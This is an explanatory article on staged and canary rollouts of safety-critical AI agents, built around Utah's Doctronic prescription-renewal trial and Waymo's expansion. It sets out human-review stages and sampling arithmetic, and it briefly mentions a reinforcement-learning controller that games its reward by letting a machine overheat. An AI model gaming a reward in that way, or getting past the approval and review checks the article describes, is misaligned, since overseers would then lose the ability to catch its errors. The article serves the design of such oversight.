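# Staged and canary rollout of safety-critical AI agents

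## What a staged rollout is and what it is for

A staged rollout puts a new system into use in steps. The system starts in a narrow setting, for few people and under close review, and its operator widens its use only when the results so far meet a stated condition. Web companies release new versions of their software this way, and drug developers test medicines similarly. The method is particularly appealing for AI agents that can injure people, because nobody knows before release how often such an agent will fail in ordinary use.

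### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, through tools, software or a physical body, to reach a goal. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists carrying out transactions and coordinating workflows on a user's behalf as typical actions. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. An agent is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or other severe harm.

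Utah has had an agent of this kind since January 2026. Doctronic runs a service there that renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls it an "autonomous AI agent". The patient proves her identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The agent checks the details against an electronic prescription network, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, and approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The patient may be harmed if the agent approves a drug that has become dangerous to take with another medicine.

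The service operates under a waiver from a state body that can suspend certain rules for a trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the trial into three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| Phase One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
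| Phase Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Phase Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

A stage is a period with its own limits on what the agent may do, for whom, and with how much review. Accounts of the first stage of Utah's AI prescription renewals differ. The draft describes it as covering 250 patients in all, while Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported 250 renewals for each category of medicine. If the limit applied to each category and there were ten categories, physicians would check 2,500 renewals in advance instead of 250, and a common class of drug could move to the next stage while a rare one stayed under full review.

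Exposure is the amount of real operation in which the agent could do harm, counted in tasks, miles, users or hours. The choice of unit matters. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests in Utah from January through September, based on company data that the radio station KUER published in October. Counting requests instead of completed renewals makes the agent look about four times as experienced.

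A gate is the stated condition that a rollout must meet before it moves to its next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, states that the agent must demonstrate consistent safety in Phase One before Phase Two can begin. The draft agreement's plan for case review lists what the company will measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault, but it sets no passing threshold for any of these measures. The 250-patient figure sets how many cases the state needs for its review, but not what results those cases must show.

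"Canary release" is a narrower term than "staged rollout". Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, with an evaluation that helps decide whether to proceed. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest, which stays on the old version, is the control group. In the chapter's example, a faulty new version of a website fails on 20% of requests. Engineers send it 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail, and comparison with the control group reveals the fault. Utah's three phases are a staged rollout but not a canary release in this sense, because physicians judge the agent's decisions one at a time and do not compare its patients with a control group.

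Rollback means returning users or traffic to the earlier version. For a website, this can be as simple as routing people back to the old servers, as *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, describes. In Utah, the earlier version is ordinary renewal by a clinician, and the draft agreement lets either the state or the company end the trial at any time. Eleven of the licensing board's 14 members asked for an immediate suspension in April 2026. The department declined, saying that physicians were still reviewing every refill. Rollback can also be automatic. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, suggests triggers such as an alert that data has leaked or an abnormal pattern in the tools an agent calls.

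### Where the practice comes from

The term "canary" comes from coal mining. Before the First World War, the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed that miners take canaries underground, because poisonous gas overcomes a small, fast-breathing bird sooner than a person. Web engineers borrowed the word for a release that reaches a few users first. Jez Humble and Dave Farley described the technique in their book *Continuous Delivery*, and by 2014, according to *Canary Release*, companies had practised it for some time under names such as "phased" or "incremental" rollout. Facebook's first canary was visible only to its own employees.

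Medicine also introduces new drugs in stages. Researchers normally give a drug first to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose and look for early signs of danger. They then test whether it has any effect on the disease in a larger group of patients. Finally, trials with hundreds or thousands of patients compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Years may pass between the first volunteer and the first ordinary prescription, whereas a software canary can last minutes or hours. The Utah trial combines the two approaches. It has phases and a state supervisor, like a drug trial, but the patients in its first phase were already customers with real prescriptions to renew, like the users in a software canary.

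In 2019 OpenAI released a language model in stages. In February it announced GPT-2, which continues any text a user gives it, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Each stage made a more powerful model available for anyone to download, but OpenAI could not control how many people used it. It also could not roll back a release, because it had no way to recall copies from other people's computers. An operator that runs an agent on its own servers has far more control over both the number of users and rollback.

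### What a rollout can widen

A web canary mostly expands by increasing the share of users who get the new version. The operator can choose those users at random or by profile, or start with employees or a single region. With agents, the operator can also gradually expand the settings they work in and their freedom to act without review. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent canary as a run with limits on traffic, permissions, workload or scope of execution. The paper notes that splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises documents.

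The settings make up the agent's operating domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to act. For a car these are roads and weather, and for the Utah agent they are a list of medicines and a type of task. The Utah agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or touch controlled substances. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, once the system has proved safe. A clean record on renewals would be little evidence that the agent can write new prescriptions safely, because a renewal starts from a diagnosis another clinician has already made, while a first prescription needs a new one.

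The number of people served can grow while everything else stays the same. One founder spoke of tens of thousands of patients in the first year, far more than the 2,317 requests that had come in by the end of September.

Most proposed ladders for agents are based on how much an agent may do without review. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for assessing agents in companies, has five levels. An agent at Level 0 works only in a sandbox, cut off from real systems and sensitive data. At Level 1 it can retrieve and summarise approved information but takes no action, and at Level 2 it prepares actions that a human must approve. At Level 3 it can take limited actions within set authority, and at Level 4 it can carry out whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. The framework recommends that most companies begin at Levels 1 and 2. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar ladder of four stages,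 from "assisted" to "governed" autonomy, and argue that agents should move up on the basis of demonstrated reliability. Both ladders are designs supported by argument. Cheng and colleagues illustrate theirs with an email agent, which they say is neither a production deployment nor an empirical test.

An agent's freedom to act should be treated separately from its number of users, because a person who approves each output before it takes effect catches some of the errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) attributes the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, which are still imperfectly reliable, to this review. The paper concludes that operators should demand more reliability as an agent's autonomy increases. Utah's move from Phase One to Phase Two is an increase in autonomy. The medicines and the kind of patients stay the same, but an error that a physician would have stopped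 beforehand now reaches the patient before the physician finds it. An operator who adds new medicines and removes the prior review in the same week will also struggle to tell which change caused a rise in errors.

### Limiting harm and gathering evidence

Operators stage a rollout to limit harm while the agent's failure rate is unknown and to gather evidence that tests cannot supply.

Even in ordinary software, some defects will reach users despite testing because, as Google's engineers point out, a test environment is never identical to the live one and tests probably miss some scenarios. The problem is worse for agents because they depend on outside systems that change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* mentions databases that move and tools whose formats change after an agent has been evaluated on a fixed benchmark.

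Doctronic's record shows how test evidence can miss the task an AI is meant to perform. In its application to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That is a strong result, but urgent care involves working out what is wrong with a patient today, whereas renewing a prescription involves deciding whether a drug chosen months ago still suits a patient whose health may have changed. Live operation supplied evidence on renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI in most cases in five months of data released by the state. The company puts agreement at 97% and says there were no adverse events. Volunteer clinicians working for the state have since begun their own review, which,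 according to Nonalgorithmic, flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. These cases are a warning, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many renewals were examined. Physicians can now study each of the 13 cases, which a study of urgent care could not have produced.

The designers of a staged rollout partly choose the order in which evidence arrives, because a stage provides little evidence on questions it wasn't designed to answer. About three months after the trial launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

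### Expected harm, and a larger example

The first purpose has a simple formula behind it:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

The failure rate is the chance that a single task goes harmfully wrong, exposure is the number of tasks, and severity is the average harm from one failure. Google uses a version of this model for websites, where the damage from a bad release is proportional to the traffic it receives. Its engineers call the model very simple, and it assumes, among other things, that load is uniform.

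The Utah figures are too small for much arithmetic, so this example uses an invented agent that also renews prescriptions, but nationwide. At full scale it would handle 1,000,000 requests a month, more than 400 times what Utah's agent received in nine months. A failure is a renewal that a careful physician would have refused and that injures the patient. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, though the operator does not know this. At full scale the agent would injure about 100 patients a month. With 1% of the requests, it would handle 10,000 a month and injure about one patient a month.

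Exposure is the only one of the three factors that the operator can set directly, by changing a number in a configuration file. Better training and stricter rules may lower the failure rate, but the operator finds out by how much only after the agent has been running for a while. Severity depends on the patient's illness and on how soon somebody notices the mistake. The operator can reduce it by excluding the most dangerous drugs, as Utah did with controlled substances, but can only estimate what remains. Limiting exposure also caps the number of failures, even if the operator knows nothing about the other two factors. At 1% exposure, the hypothetical agent handles about 330 requests a day, so a rollback after one day would limit failures to about 330 even if every request went wrong.

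How well a staged rollout limits harm depends on how long the harm takes to appear, as well as on the share of requests the new version handles. If an injury takes a month to show and the system receives a million requests a month, a 1% release will have handled 10,000 requests before anyone has reason to stop it.

Using the agent in more settings or giving it more freedom to act changes other parts of the formula. Adding medicines to the list can change both the failure rate and the severity of failures, so a rate measured on the old list no longer applies. Having physicians review renewals before they are issued prevents some failures from causing harm. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad renewals, the 1% release injures an average of one patient every ten months instead of one a month. Ending the review would then multiply the expected harm by ten, even with no new users.

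Low exposure gives the operator less evidence about how safe the agent is. At full scale, the hypothetical agent would injure about 100 patients a month. In a month at 1% exposure without review, there is more than one chance in three that the operator would see no injuries.

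## From simulation to acting without review

Before an agent's decisions affect anyone, an operator can test it in a simulation, then on records of past cases, then on live cases that someone else decides. Once its decisions take effect, the operator can gradually reduce human review. The table lists seven steps in their usual order. A rollout can skip some of them. Utah's prescription trial, for example, began at the fourth.

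| Step | What the agent works on | What happens to its decisions | Typical gate to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented cases in an isolated copy | They change only the copy | It finishes the tasks without breaking a stated limit |
| Replay | Records of past cases | Evaluators compare them with what happened | It does at least as well as the existing method |
| Shadow mode | Live cases | The operator records them, and people decide | Its results hold up over many live cases |
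| Prior approval | Live cases | A person accepts or refuses each one | Refusals are rare and concern minor matters |
| Later review | Live cases | They take effect, and a person checks all of them | Errors are few, and people correct them in time |
| Sampled review | Live cases | They take effect, and a person checks a share | The sample and all other reports stay clean |
| Independent action | Live cases within fixed limits | They take effect, and people handle exceptions | None, but the agent can lose this status |

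Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose a similar ladder for agents that run computer services in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. Such an agent finds out why a service, such as an online shop or payment system, has failed and repairs it if it has permission. Their main rule is that claims about an agent should not go beyond the highest step at which it has been tested. For example, correctly explaining 95% of last year's outages does not show that an agent can repair a current one.

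### Simulation and replay

In a simulation, the agent acts on a copy of the system it will later work on. Engineers might build a small version of an online service, break something in it and ask the agent to find and repair the fault. They measure whether it succeeds, how many steps it takes and whether it breaks any rules. As long as the copy is fully isolated, nothing the agent does can damage the real system.

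Simulation is particularly useful for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes how such systems can exploit a badly specified reward in unsafe ways. For example, a cooling controller rewarded only for saving electricity might learn to let a machine run hot. The simulation will reveal the problem only if its designers have modelled what heat does to the machine.

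Simulated faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that real incidents may develop gradually, overlap or start with an outside supplier. An agent may also recognise the conventions of a test. Test results depend on the choice of score too. On OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 cases, accuracy was 76.0% when the agent only had to name the service at fault, 61.5% when it also had to give a verified chain of causes, and 20.7% when it had to find the complete set of causes. A gate set at 75% would pass this agent on the first score and fail it on the other two. The stricter scores are more relevant if the agent will go on to make repairs, because an agent that guesses the right service may still make the wrong repair.

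Replay tests the agent on real past cases, using the information available at the time. Evaluators compare its decisions with what people did and how things turned out. Zhao and colleagues recommend counting how often the agent declines to answer, because it can look accurate by attempting only easy cases. An agent that answers 40 of 100 cases with 95% accuracy gets 38 right, while one that answers 90 with 80% accuracy gets 72 right.

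The main weakness of replay is that the records show only what followed from the actions people actually took. If the agent would have done something else, nobody knows the result. For a single decision, statisticians can partly correct for this by giving each past case a weight:

estimated result = (1/N) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ

N is the number of past cases. In case i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action the old decision-maker took and yᵢ is the result. μ is the probability that the old decision-maker would take that action in that situation, and π is the probability that the new agent would. If the old controller opened a valve in one out of ten similar situations and the new one would always open it, each past case with an open valve counts ten times. If the old controller never opened the valve, there are no cases to weight, so replay cannot provide an estimate.

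The weights also multiply over a series of decisions. If each of ten decisions has a weight of 2, the whole record has a weight of 1,024, so one unusual record can dominate the estimate. Replay is therefore weaker evidence for an agent that acts over many steps than for one that makes a single recommendation. Training a controller on old records avoids the physical danger of trial and error, but the controller may behave unpredictably if real conditions differ even slightly from the records.

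Doctronic's urgent-care study shows how much a replay result depends on the measure. The AI's treatment plans almost always matched the clinicians', but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases, according to the company's proposal, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Matching treatment plans is an easier test than matching diagnoses, because in many cases the AI and the clinician disagreed on the leading diagnosis and still chose matching treatments.

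### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives live inputs and makes decisions, but the operator only records those decisions while people continue to do the work. As in real use, the agent has no hindsight and has to cope with missing or late data. The operator can measure how often it agrees with the people in charge, how quickly it reaches a decision, how often it declines to make one and how often it proposes something the evidence doesn't support. The agent should have read-only access, though it can still slow down the service it is monitoring if it runs resource-intensive searches.

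Zhao and colleagues describe an example incident that shows the limits of this step. A new version of a payment service keeps too much data in memory. The service slows down, customers' checkouts retry, and the extra traffic makes the problem worse. Restarting part of the service helps temporarily, while returning to the earlier version removes the cause. Suppose an agent in shadow mode recommends a restart and an engineer chooses the earlier version. The operator learns that they disagreed and that the engineer's choice worked, but not how long a restart would have helped or whether the agent would have noticed the fault returning.

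In shadow mode, the people doing the work decide independently of the agent as long as they can't see its answer. Their agreement with it is therefore better evidence that it is right than agreement in later steps. Once a reviewer sees the agent's proposal first, some of the agreement may come from deference.

In Phase One of Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the agent interviews the patient, and a physician judges the renewal from the information the agent has gathered. The physician can notice a wrong conclusion, but may have no way to notice that the agent failed to ask about something important. The agreement has no shadow stage, in which the company could have run the agent alongside physicians handling ordinary refill requests and compared its decisions with theirs afterwards.

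### Approval before each action

At the next step, the agent prepares an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. The operator measures how often and why reviewers refuse, and how long they take. Zhao and colleagues argue that each type of action needs preconditions, a preview, an approval, a check on the result and a way to undo the action. A precondition for restarting a server might be that another server can take over the traffic. They also recommend keeping passwords and general command access away from the language model, so that the agent cannot bypass the approval.

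Cheng and colleagues give an example of such a rule in software. Their example email agent writes a reply, then stops because its settings require approval from the person who started the task. The settings specify which event triggers the review, who reviews, what the reviewer must do and through which channel. The framework combines fixed rules with a language model that judges unclear cases, so some decisions about when to involve a person would depend on a model.

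Prior approval stops an error only if the reviewer notices it. A reviewer who has accepted several hundred good proposals in a row may begin to accept them by habit. The safety driver in a test car has an even harder task, because she must notice the mistake while the car is moving. For service agents, Zhao and colleagues list short review times and little inspection of the evidence as warning signs. They suggest honest statements of the agent's uncertainty, a screen that makes the reviewer look at the evidence, and an easy way to pass the case to someone else. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that explanations can lead people to trust an agent too much if they don't reflect how it reached its decision.

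A 99% approval rate could come from an excellent agent or an inattentive reviewer. An operator can tell these apart by planting cases that a careful reviewer should refuse. If reviewers refuse 12 out of 20 planted cases, they are catching about 60% of that kind of error. The planted cases must never take effect and must resemble the errors the agent really makes.

### Utah's prescription trial

The first stage of Utah's trial required prior approval. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The waiver lasts 12 months from when the agreement was signed in October 2025, and the company may request one extension of up to 12 more months.

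Physicians check every renewal beforehand in Phase One, every renewal afterwards in Phase Two, and only a sample in Phase Three. About three months after launch, the trial was still in Phase One.

#### Results and gates

TechTarget summarised the state's data for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

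For six or seven of every 100 requests, then, the agent was ready to approve a renewal when a physician would have wanted more information. In Phase Two, those renewals would reach the pharmacy before a physician could ask for it. A physician may want a laboratory result even when the renewal would not have hurt the patient, so 9% is not a rate of harm. Such requests may also explain part of the gap between the state's 91% agreement and the company's claimed 97%, if the company counts them differently.

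According to the state's status page, Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to analyse the cases in which its agent and the physicians disagreed, and the reported cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is useful evidence on severity, but it comes from the company's own analysis and covers only cases that a physician had already noticed.

Doctronic's agreement sets no pass mark, but the state has set one for a second company, Legion. Legion's agent may not start prescriptions or change doses, and it must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes two gates for the agent. Physicians must agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they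 review afterwards. This allows four disagreements at the first gate and nine at the second. Doctronic's 91% would fail both if Legion's reviewers counted a request for more information as a disagreement.

With a numerical gate, the state at least has to decide in advance how many errors are too many. With only 250 cases, the first gate is still fairly loose. An agent that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time has about a one in eight chance of passing it by luck. These choices matter for more than one company. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's that October.

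#### Limits on drugs

Besides controlled substances, Doctronic's list of medicines excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Clinicians licensed in Utah reviewed the list before launch, and the company removed several more drugs on their advice. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, officials proposed further limits:

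- The company should remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs.
- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the agent should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any positive answer should send the case to a physician. The first refill should last 30 days, and patients should see a physician at about day 90.
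- The agent should never renew a short, tapering course of a steroid. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

The Office also wanted current laboratory values on file before any release of the anti-clotting drugs. This fits poorly with its claim that the list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list also includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although the Office names kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

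#### Objections and replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill calls for a new clinical judgement, and that without it patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician still decided every refill. They promised to involve the board more, but objected that the board had agreed on its letter outside a public meeting.

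The reply addresses the board's concern only for Phase One. In Phase Three, most renewals would go out without a physician's judgement, which is what the board objected to. The main protection left would be the limit on how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician.

Other physicians doubted that an AI could recognise the warning signs. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, warned that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Becker's Hospital Review also reported concerns that an AI might miss subtle clues or drug interactions, and that people with addictions might manipulate it. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the physician and legal scholar Daniel Aaron gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash while asking for a renewal, leaving a clinician to work out whether the medicine is responsible.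 Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz answered that the AI makes more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A trial of this size couldn't support that claim. On manipulation, outside testers who attacked the system did find potential weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that typical users faced little risk and that hard stops prevent the agent from supplying controlled drugs.

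Critics also objected that the agent sees only part of a patient's history. The electronic prescription network records what a pharmacy supplied, but doesn't reliably include blood tests, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a medicine. The Office replied that ordinary renewals often receive little attention as well. Clinicians approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah's pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The comparison is fair, but the same memorandum concedes that it is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her in person, and past records matter most in long-term illness.

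The Office considered requiring either access to the patient's full records or a free video appointment. It rejected this because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the rule might shut out the people who would benefit most. It recommended instead that the agent encourage patients to share their records and note the reason when they refuse. This preserves access and produces data, but a patient who declines still faces the original risk.

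Responsibility for injuries was another concern. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget reported, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability. The company had malpractice insurance, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals made under the trial.

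### Coding agents

Programmers relax their review of coding agents in a similar order, but each programmer usually sets the pace. She may begin by approving every edit and command. Later she gives standing permission for harmless commands, such as running tests, and eventually she lets the agent finish a task and reads the result. Often nobody writes down a gate for moving from one step to the next, so she may grant standing permission because the agent has been reliable or because she is tired of approving each command.

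Later review works fairly well for code because version control keeps every earlier state, so the programmer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it. It works badly for commands that affect systems outside the code, such as deleting a live database or publishing a faulty package that other people install, because the damage may be done before she reads the log. It makes sense to keep requiring prior approval for these commands, however good the agent's edits have been.

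A coding agent's record on code is also weak evidence of its ability to run a live service. Zhao and colleagues cite ORCA-bench, a benchmark of 1,079 graded tasks that tests how well coding agents diagnose faults in a running system. The agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases.

### Reviewing afterwards, and reviewing a sample

When people review every action after it has taken effect, the operator can measure how many errors occur and how long they last. The delay before review matters as much as the number of errors. A physician who reviews a 30-day renewal the same evening may be able to stop the patient before the first dose, but after five weeks the patient has finished the supply. Utah's officials say the Phase Two review happens "soon after" the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline. Patients and pharmacists provide another check. Pharmacists can see which renewals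 came from the AI and may refer any of them to a physician, and the company must report how often they do.

Full review becomes expensive as use grows, so operators move to a sample. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, s the share of actions that people review and n the number of actions. The chance that a given action is both harmful and in the sample is sp. The chance of catching at least one harmful action is then:

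1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ

This assumes that the operator picks the sample at random, that errors occur independently and that reviewers recognise every error they see. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, the results are:

| Share reviewed | Chance of catching at least one | Average number of harmful actions up to the first one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 |

Full review doesn't reach 100% because there is a 37% chance that no harmful action occurs. The last column is 1/s, so it doesn't depend on how safe the agent is. With a 5% sample, an average of 19 harmful actions go unreviewed before reviewers find one. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, an operator needs about 30,000 actions under full review and about 600,000 with a 5% sample, by which point the agent would have taken about 60 harmful actions.

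Inattentive reviewers reduce these chances further. If they recognise only a share r of the harmful actions they review, sp becomes spr. A physician who looks at every renewal but overlooks 19 out of 20 bad ones catches no more than an attentive colleague who reads a random 5%. Careful review of a sample can therefore catch as many harmful actions as hurried review of everything, with a fraction of the effort.

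In the first nine months of 2026, Utah's agent completed about 65 renewals a month. At that volume, the Phase Three sample would be between three and seven renewals a month, spread over about 190 medicines. Reviewing the sample might reveal a fault that affects many patients, but would be very unlikely to reveal a rare one. Physicians could keep reviewing all of the roughly 65 renewals a month with little effort.

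The operator can catch more harmful actions by reviewing cases that look risky. In the example with 10,000 actions, if the 5% that people review contains half of the harmful actions, the chance of catching at least one rises from 5% to 39%. But this selection will miss errors that look routine, so part of the sample should remain random.

Doctronic also has a language model check every conversation. The model covers cases that physicians don't see, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a general problem with agents that check each other, and recommend using different kinds of checks, including some that follow fixed rules.

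### Acting within limits

At the last step, the agent acts without routine human review, but only within limits that software enforces. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. They would widen the agent's authority by adding more narrow, reversible actions, not by giving it general access to a computer. The agent should still have a stop switch, and people should continue to handle unfamiliar cases. The operator then tracks how often people overrule the agent, how often its actions have to be undone and which cases fall outside its limits.

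Very few of the service agents in published research have reached this stage. Of the 22 systems based on language models that Zhao and colleagues examined, 14 only advised people and six could investigate but not change anything. Two could make changes within tight restrictions, but neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in live operation that measured recovery and side effects. The survey leaves out general coding agents and products known only from marketing, so companies may be giving agents more freedom than these 22 systems have, with little published evidence on how well that works.

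An agent can also return to an earlier stage. Zhao and colleagues recommend withdrawing its authority when its tools, the evidence behind its promotion or its operating conditions change materially. If it begins to take more unsupported actions, or if the monitoring data it receives change, it should return to shadow mode until new replay and canary results support promoting it again. For example, if one data centre stops sending error logs, an agent that has learned to treat an empty log as a sign that all is well will overlook real faults there, and its earlier record will not show this problem.

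Utah's agreement has only part of this protection. The state can modify or end the trial, and changes to the company's proposal need written approval. But the proposal provides for regular updates to the agent's clinical guidelines and for using patients' outcomes in its training, and it doesn't require physicians to resume prior review after an update. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at first. A rule that returns the agent to Phase One after any material change would address that risk, but it would create more work for physicians each time.

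## Driverless cars: the longest record of staged deployment

Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers for several years and have left the longest public record of a safety-critical agent acting on its own. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the fleet at more than 4,000 cars. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026. Press counts of Waymo's service areas range from 13 to 15.

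### The operating domain of a car

A car's operating domain covers when and how fast it may drive, as well as on which roads and in what weather. In 2022, Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and when there was no heavy rain or fog. These limits made driving easier, since there are fewer pedestrians and cars at night and a slower car needs less room to stop.

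A company can also widen the domain by adding new types of passenger or vehicle. Waymo opened accounts to teenagers aged 13 to 17 in Phoenix in 2025 and had extended them to eight cities by December 2026. Even on the same roads with the same software, a 13-year-old will find it harder than an adult to cope if the car stops somewhere dangerous. When Waymo began driving a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put a specialist back in the car (Waymo, 2026).

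*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls one combination of these conditions an "operational slice". An example is one version of the software driving at 10–15 metres a second at a junction with traffic lights, on a dry city street by day. Four types of road, four speed bands, three kinds of weather and two of light already make 96 slices in a single city. A fleet can drive millions of miles and still have very little experience of some slices.

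Salako and Muhammad also warn against logs that record a failure without its type. A safety monitor can fail by braking when it shouldn't or by not braking when it should, and a log that doesn't distinguish the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious. Moving a car to new conditions adds another unknown, so Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat its failure rates before and after the move as separate quantities.

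### Opening a new city

Waymo starts in a new city by having people drive its cars to map the streets. The cars then drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel. Next they drive with that seat empty, carrying only employees. Waymo then opens rides to members of the public who have signed up, and finally to anyone who downloads the app.

In the summer of 2026, Waymo was about to remove the specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By 2 September it was gradually admitting the public in three of the four cities, after tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The employee stage in those three cities lasted a few months at most.

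The first public service area is usually small. UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* lists initial areas of about 60 square miles in Nashville, which opened in April 2026, and about 50 in San Diego, which opened on 1 September. In October, less than two months after San Diego opened, Waymo expanded there for the first time as part of an addition of nearly 250 square miles across five regions, including Nashville.

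Starting with employees limits who rides in the car. Employees know they are testing something, can report an awkward pick-up or a sudden stop, and are easy to contact afterwards. Nearby pedestrians and drivers, who were not asked to take part, encounter the same car as they would at full release.

Waymo says it judges readiness through its Safety Case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. Before its first driverless freeway trips, Waymo (2024) explained that this evidence comes from structured testing, simulation and driving on public roads. These public accounts describe the kinds of evidence the company considers, but give no pass mark like the one Utah set for Legion. Outsiders can therefore see that Waymo has passed a gate but can't check by how much.

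### Freeways

Freeways are simpler than city streets in some ways because they have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but a car at 65 miles an hour has almost five times the kinetic energy it has at 30. The San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time* cites Wendy Ju of Cornell, who pointed out that a car at that speed must interpret what other drivers are doing far down the road. Stopping in a freeway lane is also a poor response when the software can't determine what to do.

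#### Two years of preparation

Waymo opened freeways to employees in Phoenix in January 2024. Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’* contrasted this "phased approach" with the troubles of Cruise, which had recently had to stop operating in California. Waymo opened freeways to employees in the San Francisco Bay Area in August (Hope, 2024, *Waymo Starts Driverless Rides on San Francisco Freeways*). It also rehearsed rare events on closed tracks and in simulation. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* lists complex merges, motorcyclists riding between lanes and vehicle malfunctions at high speed.

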